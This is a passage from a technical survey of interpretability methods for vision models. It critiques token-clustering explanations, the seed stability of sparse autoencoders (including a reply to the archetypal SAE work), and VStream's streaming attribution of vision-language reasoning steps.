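SPiT starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges each region with its most similar neighbour. After four rounds, a 224 by 224 image has about 197 regions on average, close to the usual number of patches. SPiT encodes each region's colours, shape, position and texture in one token, then passes the tokens to an ordinary vision transformer. Each token therefore describes only its own region until the first attention step.

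Aasan and colleagues did measure faithfulness, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of a heat map. They compared LIME with two heat maps taken from inside the network, one from attention and one from PCA of the tokens. On a standard vision transformer, LIME had the best comprehensiveness, 0.244 against 0.206 and 0.160 for the internal maps. On SPiT, both internal maps beat LIME on comprehensiveness but still trailed it on sufficiency, though by less than on the standard model.

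As a control, Aasan and colleagues also trained a model on random irregular regions. Its internal maps did worse than LIME, so irregular shapes alone don't explain the improvement, which probably comes from regions that follow the edges of objects. However, the scores only measure how well heat maps over the tokens rank regions, so they don't establish that a region's token still describes only that region in late layers.

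SPiT divides an image into regions using a fixed, unlearned rule, so two models trained with different seeds would produce the same regions, though they might assign them different importance. Aasan and colleagues didn't test whether the heat maps from such models agree.

#### ClustViT: clusters for speed

ClustViT assigns each token to one of a few clusters or leaves it unclustered. It replaces each cluster with the average of its tokens and runs the remaining blocks on the shorter sequence. Segmentation needs an output for every patch, so a final module restores the full set by combining each cluster's updated token with the original tokens. Information from the original tokens can therefore also reach the output without passing through the clusters.

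Montello and colleagues evaluated segmentation quality and speed, since their aim is efficiency. They did not measure faithfulness or agreement between training runs. Their largest reduction in operations, by a factor of 2.18 on underwater photographs, lowered the overlap with the true regions from 69.9% to 62.0%. On images of weeds, which are mostly background, one version halved the computation without any loss.

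These clusters would make poor explanations even if they passed a removal test. ClustViT learns them from human segmentation labels, numbering the classes in each training image from most to least common, so cluster 1 might be sky in one photograph and floor in another. Separately trained copies would probably produce similar clusters, but only because they had learned from the same labels.

#### DisParQ: everything through the clusters

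DisParQ deals most directly with the routes that bypass PaCa-ViT's clusters. It learns a bank of 1,024 concepts from the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv2, without class labels. For each image, it selects 16 concepts and assigns every position on a 32 by 32 grid to exactly one of them. It also gives each selected concept a code, called an attribute, that describes how the concept looks in that image. A small transformer then predicts DINOv2's CLS token from the concept map and attributes alone, and a linear classifier takes only this prediction as input.

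Each image is described in 5,792 bits: 4,096 for the map, 160 for the names of the concepts and 1,536 for the attributes. The map of named parts is the easiest element to read, but removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points in an ablation. Each attribute has 96 bits, far more than needed to record the type of a wheel, and Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes contain some information about the class. They also note that DINOv2's tokens can carry information from outside the displayed region, so a wheel concept could identify the car partly by its bonnet.

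DisParQ's removal test resembles the direct experiment that PaCa-ViT lacks. Pardyl and colleagues delete a concept from the map, give its positions to the strongest remaining concept, and record how much the predicted class's score drops. This avoids black pixels and zeroed vectors, though the new combination of parts may still be unusual. In their examples, the four most important of the 16 concepts account for 56% to 100% of the total drop, whereas equal contributions would give 25%. The total excludes concepts whose removal raises the score. If two concepts are near copies, removing one reassigns its positions to the other and changes the score little, so removing concepts one at a time again underestimates the importance of those that can replace each other.

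Because there are only 16 concepts, one could avoid this problem by running the small transformer on all 65,535 possible sets of remaining concepts for an image. That would give the complete list of removal effects, which is infeasible for 196 separate tokens. The list would still explain only the part of the system after the concepts, not how DINOv2 computed the tokens. DisParQ can also match DINOv2's accuracy while making different mistakes.

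Pardyl and colleagues trained their main models with a single seed, but they repeated several ablations with three seeds and reported how much the scores varied. In one set of runs, a measure of how consistently concepts cover the same part across images was 15.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Runs with similar scores can still find different concepts. For example, one run's concepts could divide a bird into head and body, and another's could divide it into front and back.

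## Archetypal autoencoders: whether repeated runs find the same concepts

Training a concept dictionary twice on the same network can produce two different sets of concepts, and the difference must come from the method. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured this difference for sparse autoencoders on vision models and proposed a design that seemed to remove most of it. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued in *Ablating Archetypes* that the improvement came from the experimental set-up, because every run of the new design had started with the same dictionary.

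### Why runs differ

Suppose there are six tokens, each a single number: two beak tokens at 0 and 1, two water tokens at 10 and 11, and two sky tokens at 20 and 21. If k-means starts with centroids at 0, 10 and 20, it finds the three pairs, with a total squared distance of 1.5. If it starts at 0, 1 and 15, each beak token gets its own centroid and the other four tokens share one, which moves to 15.5. Every token is now closest to its assigned centroid, so the algorithm stops with a total of 101. This is a local optimum, meaning that no further step of the algorithm improves the result, although a much better solution exists.

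With k-means, analysts usually try many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total squared distance. Selecting runs this way is less helpful for sparse autoencoders, because runs with different dictionaries can reconstruct the tokens equally well. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five sparse autoencoders on one layer of DINOv2. Each left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, even though their concepts differed.

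A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and learns in small steps from batches of tokens, so both the starting weights and the order of the data affect the result. The number of clusters matters too. With two clusters instead of three, k-means has to merge two of the groups in the example. A method that chooses this number automatically, such as VTCD, may choose a different number when the sample changes.

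### Measuring agreement between runs

When each token belongs to exactly one cluster, the usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of tokens. Let $N_1$ be the number of pairs that the first run puts in the same cluster, $N_2$ the number for the second run, $N_{12}$ the number that both runs put together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{N_{12} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(N_1+N_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N},$$

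where $E$ is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance. Identical partitions score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. The numbering of the clusters doesn't matter, and the two runs can have different numbers of clusters.

In the example, the six tokens form 15 pairs. The good solution puts 3 pairs together (one each for beak, water and sky), and the local optimum puts 6 together, all among the water and sky tokens. Both runs put the same 2 pairs together and the same 8 apart, so they agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67%. Chance alone would put 3 × 6 / 15 = 1.2 pairs together in both runs, so the adjusted index is only (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2) = 0.24. The index is also 0.24 between the beak-and-water and mixed groupings from the earlier six-token example, which led to opposite explanations.

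Dictionaries need a different measure, because a token can use several entries at once. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each concept in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. If both dictionaries have $k$ concepts, the score is

$$\text{stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\bigl(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr),$$

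where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Suppose one run finds beak, water and sky, and another finds A, B and C, with these cosines:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Water | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Taking the highest values first pairs beak with A and sky with C, which leaves water with B and gives an average of 0.70. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs beak with B and water with A, for an average of 0.83. A looser measure matches each concept to its nearest neighbour, so beak and water both match A and the average rises to 0.87.

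Unrelated dictionaries score above 0 on the looser measure, because among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.13 on average.

### Stability and the number of clusters

Clustering theory gives little support for choosing the number of clusters at which repeated runs agree best. This method assumes that a wrong number would produce arbitrary results. But if k-means always found the lowest possible total squared distance between points and their cluster centers, its runs on large samples would agree whenever only one partition had that lowest total. Whether there is only one such partition depends on the symmetry of the data, not on whether the number of clusters is right.

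| Tokens | Clusters requested | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups at 0, 10 and 25 | 2 | Always merge the groups at 0 and 10 |
| Equal groups at 0, 10 and 20 | 2 | Merge the middle group with either neighbour |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 30, with no groups | 2 | Always split at about 15 |

Two is the wrong number of clusters in all three cases, but this shows up as instability only when the groups are equally spaced. With one token per group, merging the groups at 0 and 10 gives a squared error of 50, and merging those at 10 and 25 gives 112.5, so small changes in the sample don't affect which pair is merged. When the groups are equally spaced, both mergers give 50, and the choice depends on the sample.

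In practice, k-means can also get stuck in a local optimum, which makes results unstable even with the right number of clusters, as in the first example. So when runs disagree, an analyst shouldn't rely on just one, but the disagreement doesn't identify the cause. Runs can also agree on clusters that merge two different things or divide a continuous range at an arbitrary point.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

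Much of the evidence on seeds comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries on one part of Llama 3 8B. Runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K strongest entries for each token, depended more on the seed than autoencoders that use a penalty to discourage many active entries. They concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

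Fel and colleagues found a similar problem in vision. They trained each method four times on the same ImageNet tokens, changing only the seed, and computed the Hungarian score. These are their results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
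| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder (a learned threshold per entry) | 0.539 | 89.9% |

The older factorisation methods were much more stable than the ordinary autoencoders but reconstructed the tokens much less accurately. The archetypal autoencoders seemed to combine the stability of the factorisation methods with the accuracy of the ordinary autoencoders. Changing 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed gave similar results.

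*Archetypal SAEs*, a shorter account of the work by Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), describes a stability near 0.5 as meaning that each retraining of the autoencoder replaces almost half of the concepts. The average alone doesn't establish this. Half the concepts could return exactly while the others have no match, or every concept could return at 60 degrees to its old direction. The individual cosines would distinguish these cases.

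### Building concepts from data points

An ordinary autoencoder can place a concept anywhere in the space of token vectors, including in directions with no real tokens. Fel and colleagues suspected that this freedom causes the instability. They therefore adapted archetypal analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s, and required every concept to lie in the convex hull of the data. The convex hull contains every convex mixture of the data points, such as 70% one token and 30% another. This is the kind of weighted average that the Minkowski hypothesis proposes for tokens.

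The training set has over 250 million DINOv2 tokens, far too many for a separate weight on each. Fel and colleagues replaced them with 32,000 k-means centroids. If $C$ is the matrix of centroids, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains the weights for one concept. The matrix $\Lambda$ lets concepts move a limited distance outside the hull, which restores most of the lost accuracy. The training algorithm adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves the centroids fixed.

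Fel and colleagues also offer a theorem about stability. If two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries with $k$ concepts is at most

$$\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\lVert A\rVert_F, \lVert A'\rVert_F).$$

This bound does not explain why runs should agree. When two runs use identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the second term remains and is large enough to allow any two dictionaries inside the hull. Suppose the data are three perpendicular vectors of length 1, for beak, water and sky. A dictionary containing beak three times and one containing water three times share no concept, but they are only about 2.4 apart, and the bound allows a distance of 6.

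### The shared start

In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each concept starts as one of the centroids. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the archetypal runs all used the same centroids. These runs therefore began with identical dictionaries and differed only in the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. The ordinary autoencoders used for comparison began with different random dictionaries.

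Brzozowski and Chung wanted to separate the effect of the starting dictionary from the effect of the hull. They took an example notebook published by Fel and colleagues and gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same centroids as its starting dictionary. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity of the matched concepts, so lower values mean better agreement.

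| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | Shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the same initialization, the ordinary autoencoder was much more stable than the archetypal one on both models, and it also explained more variance. The hull constraint was therefore not necessary for stability, and here it seems to have reduced it. Brzozowski and Chung also report results for an archetypal autoencoder without the constraint, which exactly match those of the TopK autoencoder with shared centroids. As they explain, the two are the same model written differently, so this result adds no further evidence.

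The DINOv2 comparison doesn't include archetypal runs with different starts, which would test the constraint most directly. Brzozowski and Chung ran this test on Pythia, using the nearest-neighbour version of the measure to track the distance between two runs during training. The distance between the archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while the distance between two ordinary TopK runs fell to 0.17. The archetypal runs converged at about half the rate of the TopK runs, even though they used the same centroids, which should have helped them agree.

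Brzozowski and Chung used images of only one class, rabbits, in the vision experiment. In the language experiments, they used one layer of one model and didn't try other settings. They acknowledge that longer training could change the order of the methods. The archetypal distance they report on DINOv2, 0.243, is more than three times the 0.073 implied by Fel and colleagues' score of 0.927. The reply shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not how the methods would have compared in the original, much larger experiment if all had started independently.

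The reply's two language experiments also gave different results for archetypal runs with a shared start. In the experiment that tracked distance over time, the distance between runs stayed at about 0 throughout. In the experiment reported in the table, it ended at 0.170. The experiments used different texts, training lengths and measures of distance, any of which could explain the difference.

Fel and colleagues do not seem to have responded directly by early December 2026.

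### Why agreement after a shared start is weak evidence

A low final distance between two runs may mean only that they started with similar dictionaries and training changed them little. With a learning rate of zero, for example, two runs with the same starting dictionary would agree perfectly without learning anything. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start far apart move closer together. Stabilisation is better evidence that the data determine the concepts, because the runs did not start out in agreement.

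A shared start can still be useful, because if a research group publishes its centroids, others can rebuild nearly the same dictionary and discuss the same concepts. Unlike a random start, the centroids also contain information about the data. To test how far the data determine them, one could rerun k-means with a new seed and a new sample for every autoencoder and compare the finished dictionaries.

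Other stability checks may have the same weakness. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained autoencoders on PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text, with a different seed and data order. In over 99.5% of cases, a feature's best match in the new run had the same index among the dictionary's 16,384 features. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so independent random starts would almost never produce this result, and the two runs must have shared some starting point. The average cosine similarity of 0.93 between features with the same index is therefore weaker evidence of reproducibility than it appears.

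### When the vectors are far from zero

Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because both have the same large first coordinate. Their mean is (10, 0). Subtracting the mean from each leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

The example exaggerates the problem, since any two different vectors point in exactly opposite directions after their own mean is subtracted. In practice, an analyst subtracts the mean of all the tokens. When Brzozowski and Chung did this, the average cosine between k-means centroids within each model fell from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2 and from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia. Without this correction, concepts that stay near the data look similar whatever they represent, so a method that keeps its concepts there could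 score higher on stability for this reason alone.

Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the data, which includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. They centred the data in the comparison above, so failing to subtract the mean can't explain the large effect of the shared start.

A rough estimate suggests that centring is the smaller of the two problems in the original experiment. Fel and colleagues report each dictionary's stable rank, and its inverse is the share of the concepts' squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. That share is 17% (1/5.89) for the archetypal dictionary and less than 1% for the TopK dictionary. If that direction is the uncorrected mean, two otherwise unrelated archetypal concepts would have a cosine of about 0.17, and removing it would lower the archetypal score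 only from 0.927 to about 0.91, still far above the TopK score of 0.542.

### Different concepts for the same structure

Two runs can find the same things and still get a low matching score. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many properties, such as colour, temperature or the day of the week, vary continuously, and that networks represent them along curves and surfaces. An autoencoder can cover such a surface with local concepts in many equally good ways. Fel and Lubana, who led the archetypal paper, also co-wrote this study, but it appeared in April 2026, before the reply.

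Suppose a network represents hues as points on a circle. One run places four concepts at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another places them at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Each run can rebuild every hue exactly from two neighbouring concepts, but the best match between the runs has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. The network represents the same hues in both cases, and only the boundaries between the concepts have moved. A claim about "the orange concept" would therefore depend on the run, unlike a claim about the whole circle.

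Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for something similar in a language model. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This fits better with some concepts returning and others disappearing than with every concept shifting a little.

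The unstable features did not return individually, but together they occupied similar regions in every run. The main directions among the unstable features of one run also described those of the other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This mechanism can therefore cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

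As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Newer remedies

One remedy is to choose concepts by how often they recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several independent runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They initialized a new autoencoder with these features and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. Two autoencoders built from the same pool would share a starting point, as the archetypal runs did, but here independent runs had already found the features. The brief training also made some features less stable again, so it is better to judge a feature by the original runs than by agreement between the finished autoencoders.

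In separate work, Brzozowski and Chung propose another remedy, aligned training. It ties the weights that detect each feature to the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. They report better stability and reconstruction, with fewer features that never activate.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that computes how strongly each concept is present. An ordinary encoder makes a quick estimate in one pass, and the errors in this estimate then affect how the dictionary changes. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for every token $x$. With the dictionary fixed, it looks for strengths $a_j \ge 0$ that minimise

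$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert x - b - \sum_j a_j d_j \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $\lambda$ controls how many concepts are active. The penalty makes the strengths too small, so ConSDL recomputes them without it, using only the concepts already selected. It also pushes apart similar concepts that are active on the same token.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and two language models, with three seeds for each configuration. On average, concepts matched across seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and their strengths across inputs had a correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages of six other autoencoders, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure. ConSDL therefore improves on good existing methods mainly in the consistency of when concepts are active, not of their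 directions. The comparison did not include archetypal autoencoders. On one language model, training ConSDL with the largest dictionary took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK autoencoder.

Duplicate concepts can also inflate agreement, as an ablation in the same study shows. On CLIP, a version of ConSDL that didn't push similar concepts apart had a higher matching score than the full method, 0.85 against 0.78. But 5,564 of its 12,288 concepts were duplicates, compared with 1 in the full version. Duplicates are easy to match because a concept can be paired with any of the copies. Two dictionaries that each contained only three copies of a beak concept would agree perfectly, even though neither represented the water or the sky.

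Choi and colleagues also used artificial data with a known dictionary. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and the true strengths (0.99). This is the best argument for using run stability as evidence about concepts. However, the artificial data were sums of a few fixed directions, as these methods assume. Real tokens may not have that structure, and ConSDL's runs agreed less on real models than on artificial data.

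### Whether the model uses a stable concept

Even concepts with similar directions can have different effects, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li tested this by removing a concept from one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP and recording how the encoder's output changed, then doing the same with the matching concept found by an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

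Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained concepts, or when the second autoencoder had random, fixed directions.

A simpler calculation at the edited layer explains why a moderately similar direction is not enough. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the concepts' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ the overall strength of the second concept relative to the first. The relative squared difference between what the two concepts add to the tokens is

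$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

If two concepts are active on the same tokens with the same strength, so $r$ and $\rho$ are 1, but their directions have a cosine of 0.7, Gerasimov and colleagues would count them as the same feature. Li would not, because the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, above the limit of 0.25. When Li used this calculation to predict which pairs would pass, the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images, so researchers can use it to screen concepts before running the ablation, which takes more compute.

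Some evidence suggests that stable concepts matter more to a model. In GPT-2, removing stable features harmed next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well, so measuring stability revealed a problem that plausibility scores did not.

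These results concern groups of features, and a particular stable concept may still have no effect on a prediction. An autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, so it should find any strong and regular pattern in them, including patterns that later layers ignore. For example, if a classifier reads only the CLS token, independent runs could find the same clusters in its final patch tokens, even though removing those clusters would not change the prediction.

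Fel and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on whether the classifier uses the concepts. For each class, they found the concept whose direction was most similar to the classifier's weights, then averaged these similarities across classes. With 32,000 concepts on a ViT, the relaxed archetypal dictionary scored up to 0.50 and the TopK dictionary 0.29. The reply does not address this advantage, which may be real even if the stability claim is wrong. But the score uses only the best concept for each class, so most of the dictionary could be irrelevant to the classifier without lowering the score.

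Li's test comes closer still because it changes the network's activations, but it measures changes in all the output tokens rather than in a class score. It also includes concepts with effects as small as a hundred-millionth of the output's squared size, so a pair can pass because removing the concept has the same negligible effect in both runs.

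## VStream: token clusters used to follow a model's reasoning about an image

Many recent vision-language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An explanation can then show which parts of the image each written step depends on. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, April 2026) introduces VStream, which does this with clusters of image patches. VStream predicts how much less probable a step would become if the model could not attend to a given cluster, and displays the predictions while the model is still writing.

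### How an image reaches a language model

Qwen3-VL, one of the models that VStream explains, has three parts (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A vision transformer turns the image into patch tokens. The merger, a small network, combines each 2 by 2 block of patch tokens into one image token, so a grid of 28 by 28 becomes 196 image tokens. Each image token has the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes one sequence containing the image tokens, the question and the text it has generated so far. It outputs a probability for every possible next text token, one of those tokens is added to the sequence, and the process repeats. The "Thinking" version was trained to write reasoning steps before its answer.

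The image also enters by a second route, called DeepStack. Separate mergers process patch tokens from three intermediate levels of the vision transformer, and the model adds the results to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. Each image token receives information at four points, but always at the same position in the sequence. If text tokens can't attend to that position in any layer, they can't get any of this information from it.

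### Blocking attention to a cluster

VStream forms its clusters with a separate vision transformer, DINOv3. The method shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 196 patches. It then merges similar patches by agglomerative clustering, at each step choosing the merger that adds the least variance within clusters. Merging stops at a fixed distance, so the number of clusters depends on the image and ranges from 16 to 128.

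Many of these clusters are small. The median image in the collection of everyday photographs has 48 clusters, or about four patches each. With 128 clusters, the average is one and a half patches, so many clusters contain only one patch.

To measure a cluster's true effect on a step, VStream blocks attention to the cluster's image tokens and computes the probability of the same words again. Let $S$ be the text tokens of the step, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $I$ the image and $R_k$ the cluster. The drop in log-probability is

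$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \bigl[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid I \text{ without } R_k,\, y_{<t})\bigr],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the question and all the text before $y_t$. Suppose the model looks at a duck on a lake and writes "flat bill", and then "duck". Blocking the beak cluster might have these effects:

| Words | Probability with the full image | Probability with the beak blocked | Drop in log-probability |
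|---|---|---|---|
| "flat" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| "bill" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| "flat bill" as one step | 0.40 | 0.04 | 2.30 |
| "duck", in the next step | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The beak matters a great deal for the first step and hardly at all for the second. But the second result is calculated with the words "flat bill" still in the text, so the model can conclude "duck" from those words without attending to the beak again. If it had to write the first step again with the beak blocked, it might describe something else and reach a different answer. The words already written play the same role here as the preserved CLS token did in LAD's deletion test.

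Like dropping tokens, blocking attention adds nothing artificial to the image. The softmax divides the cluster's share of the attention among the remaining tokens. However, the vision transformer has already mixed information between patches, so other image tokens may still contain information about the beak.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, provide some evidence on how much an object's own tokens matter. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then replaced the original photograph's tokens at the object's location with those from the edited version. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, replacing the tokens at the language model's input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour, while replacing only the DeepStack features changed none. Answers about a second, unedited object almost never changed.

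So the tokens at an object's location usually determine what Qwen3-VL answers about its colour, which is reassuring for VStream. But at least a quarter of the answers stayed the same, and Du and colleagues note that the replaced tokens can carry information from outside the object. The questions also required only a short answer about one simple property, whereas a reasoning step may depend on how several objects relate.

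### Predicting the effect from attention

Measuring the effects directly takes one extra run of the model per cluster, so 50 clusters need 50 runs. VStream avoids this by training a linear estimator that predicts the effect from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. For each step and cluster, it averages the attention from the step's words to the cluster's image tokens, separately for every head in every layer. On Qwen3-VL this gives a list $f_{S,k}$ of 1,152 numbers, and the predicted effect is

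$$\hat\Delta_k(S) = w^\top f_{S,k},$$

where $w$ contains one learned weight per head.

The weights are useful because some heads attend strongly to parts of the image that don't affect the text. Suppose there are only two heads. The first gives an average attention of 0.02 to the beak and 0.20 to the water, and the second gives 0.10 to the beak and 0.01 to the water. Averaging the heads ranks the water (0.105) above the beak (0.06). If training instead gives the first head a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 20, the scores become 2.02 for the beak and 0.40 for the water.

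Kang and colleagues train the estimator on 2,000 examples. For each example, they block 32 random sets of clusters, where each cluster has a 50% chance of being in a set, and record the real drops. The estimator's prediction for a set is the sum of its clusters' scores, and training maximises the correlation between predicted and real drops. This takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Like VTCD's random removals, blocking random sets gives some credit to clusters that can substitute for each other, although a sum can't represent that losing both is much worse than losing either one.

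Correlation ignores scale, so the estimator learns the relative sizes of the drops but not their actual sizes in log-probability. The reported R² of 0.65 matches the square of the reported correlation of 0.81, so it describes the fit after the best rescaling. Even then, about a third of the variation remains unexplained. Small neural networks with over 60 times as many parameters raised R² only to 0.66 or 0.67. Attention weights alone may not contain much more information about the drops, since they leave out what the attended tokens contain.

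Averaging over a cluster's tokens also discards the cluster's size. A cluster of 20 tokens that each receive an attention weight of 0.01 supplies 20% of a head's input, and a cluster of two such tokens supplies 2%. Both have the same average, so VStream predicts the same effect for both. Summing instead, or giving the estimator the cluster's size as an extra input, would be easy to test.

### Tests on four models and five types of task

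Kang and colleagues tested VStream on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.1V, MiMo-VL and Cosmos-Reason1, which all write reasoning steps and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks covered everyday photographs, scanned documents, science questions, mathematics with diagrams, and writing code that reproduces a chart or web page. The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and real ablation effects. On Qwen3-VL it was 0.72 for VStream, 0.71 for AttnLRP (which traces the output back through the network layer by layer), 0.40 for raw attention and 0.31 for random scores.

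The last number is surprising, because random scores should have a rank correlation of about zero with anything. Cluster size is a likely reason. For the competing methods, the software adds up the scores of all tokens in a cluster, so larger clusters get higher totals even when the scores are random and positive, and blocking a larger cluster probably has a larger effect. Ranking the clusters by size alone would be a good baseline, which raw attention, at 0.40, might barely beat.

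A second comparison averages over all models and tasks and includes the time each method adds per text token. The top-five drop is the fall in log-probability from blocking the five highest-scoring clusters together.

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-five drop | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| LibraGrad (corrected gradients) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 12 |
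| Feature ablation | 0.72 | 1.02 | 150 |
| VStream | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.1 |

VStream is nearly as accurate as feature ablation and about 71 times faster. Clustering adds about 45 milliseconds per image and attribution runs in the background, so the user hardly notices either. VStream and AttnLRP have almost the same rank correlation, so VStream's main benefit over AttnLRP is speed.

Feature ablation's score of 0.72 also needs an explanation, because the correlation should be 1 if the method measures the effect of blocking each cluster and the test compares its scores with those same effects. Feature ablation may have removed single tokens instead of clusters, or the test may have blocked random sets of clusters, whose joint effects differ from the sum of their individual effects. Without knowing which happened, readers can't easily judge how much VStream's score of 0.70 could improve.

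The estimator transfers moderately well between tasks. On Qwen3-VL, an estimator trained on mathematics scored 0.63 on science questions, which have similar diagrams, but only 0.54 on documents, where one trained on documents scored 0.70. Kang and colleagues say most transfers retain 75–90% of the performance, but they measure from zero. Measured from the 0.31 that random scores achieve, the mathematics estimator keeps about 59% of the document-trained estimator's advantage. Training on a mixture of all five task types avoids this loss, averaging 0.72. On medical scans, which weren't in the training data, VStream scored 0.67 and AttnLRP 0.66.

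### Clusters borrowed from another model

The language model never receives DINOv3's tokens or computes DINOv3's clusters. A score for the beak cluster is evidence that the text depends on tokens in that area, but not that Qwen3-VL processes the beak as a unit. The network might divide the same area differently or not at all. PaCa-ViT, by contrast, uses the clusters on its maps in its own computation.

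Borrowing clusters has practical advantages. The same clusters can serve all four models, so an analyst can compare how strongly each model depends on the same part of a picture. They are also probably easier to name than groups of a language model's own image tokens would be. To check only whether a reasoning step about a chart's legend depends on the legend, an analyst needs a clean outline of the legend.

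Kang and colleagues found that DINOv3 clusters gave higher rank correlations than random rectangles or Voronoi cells, which group patches by the nearest of several points. K-means with 16, 32, 64 and 128 clusters scored 0.58, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.70 for agglomerative clustering. Features from other vision transformers averaged 0.63 for CLIP and 0.65 for SigLIP, compared with 0.72 for DINOv3.

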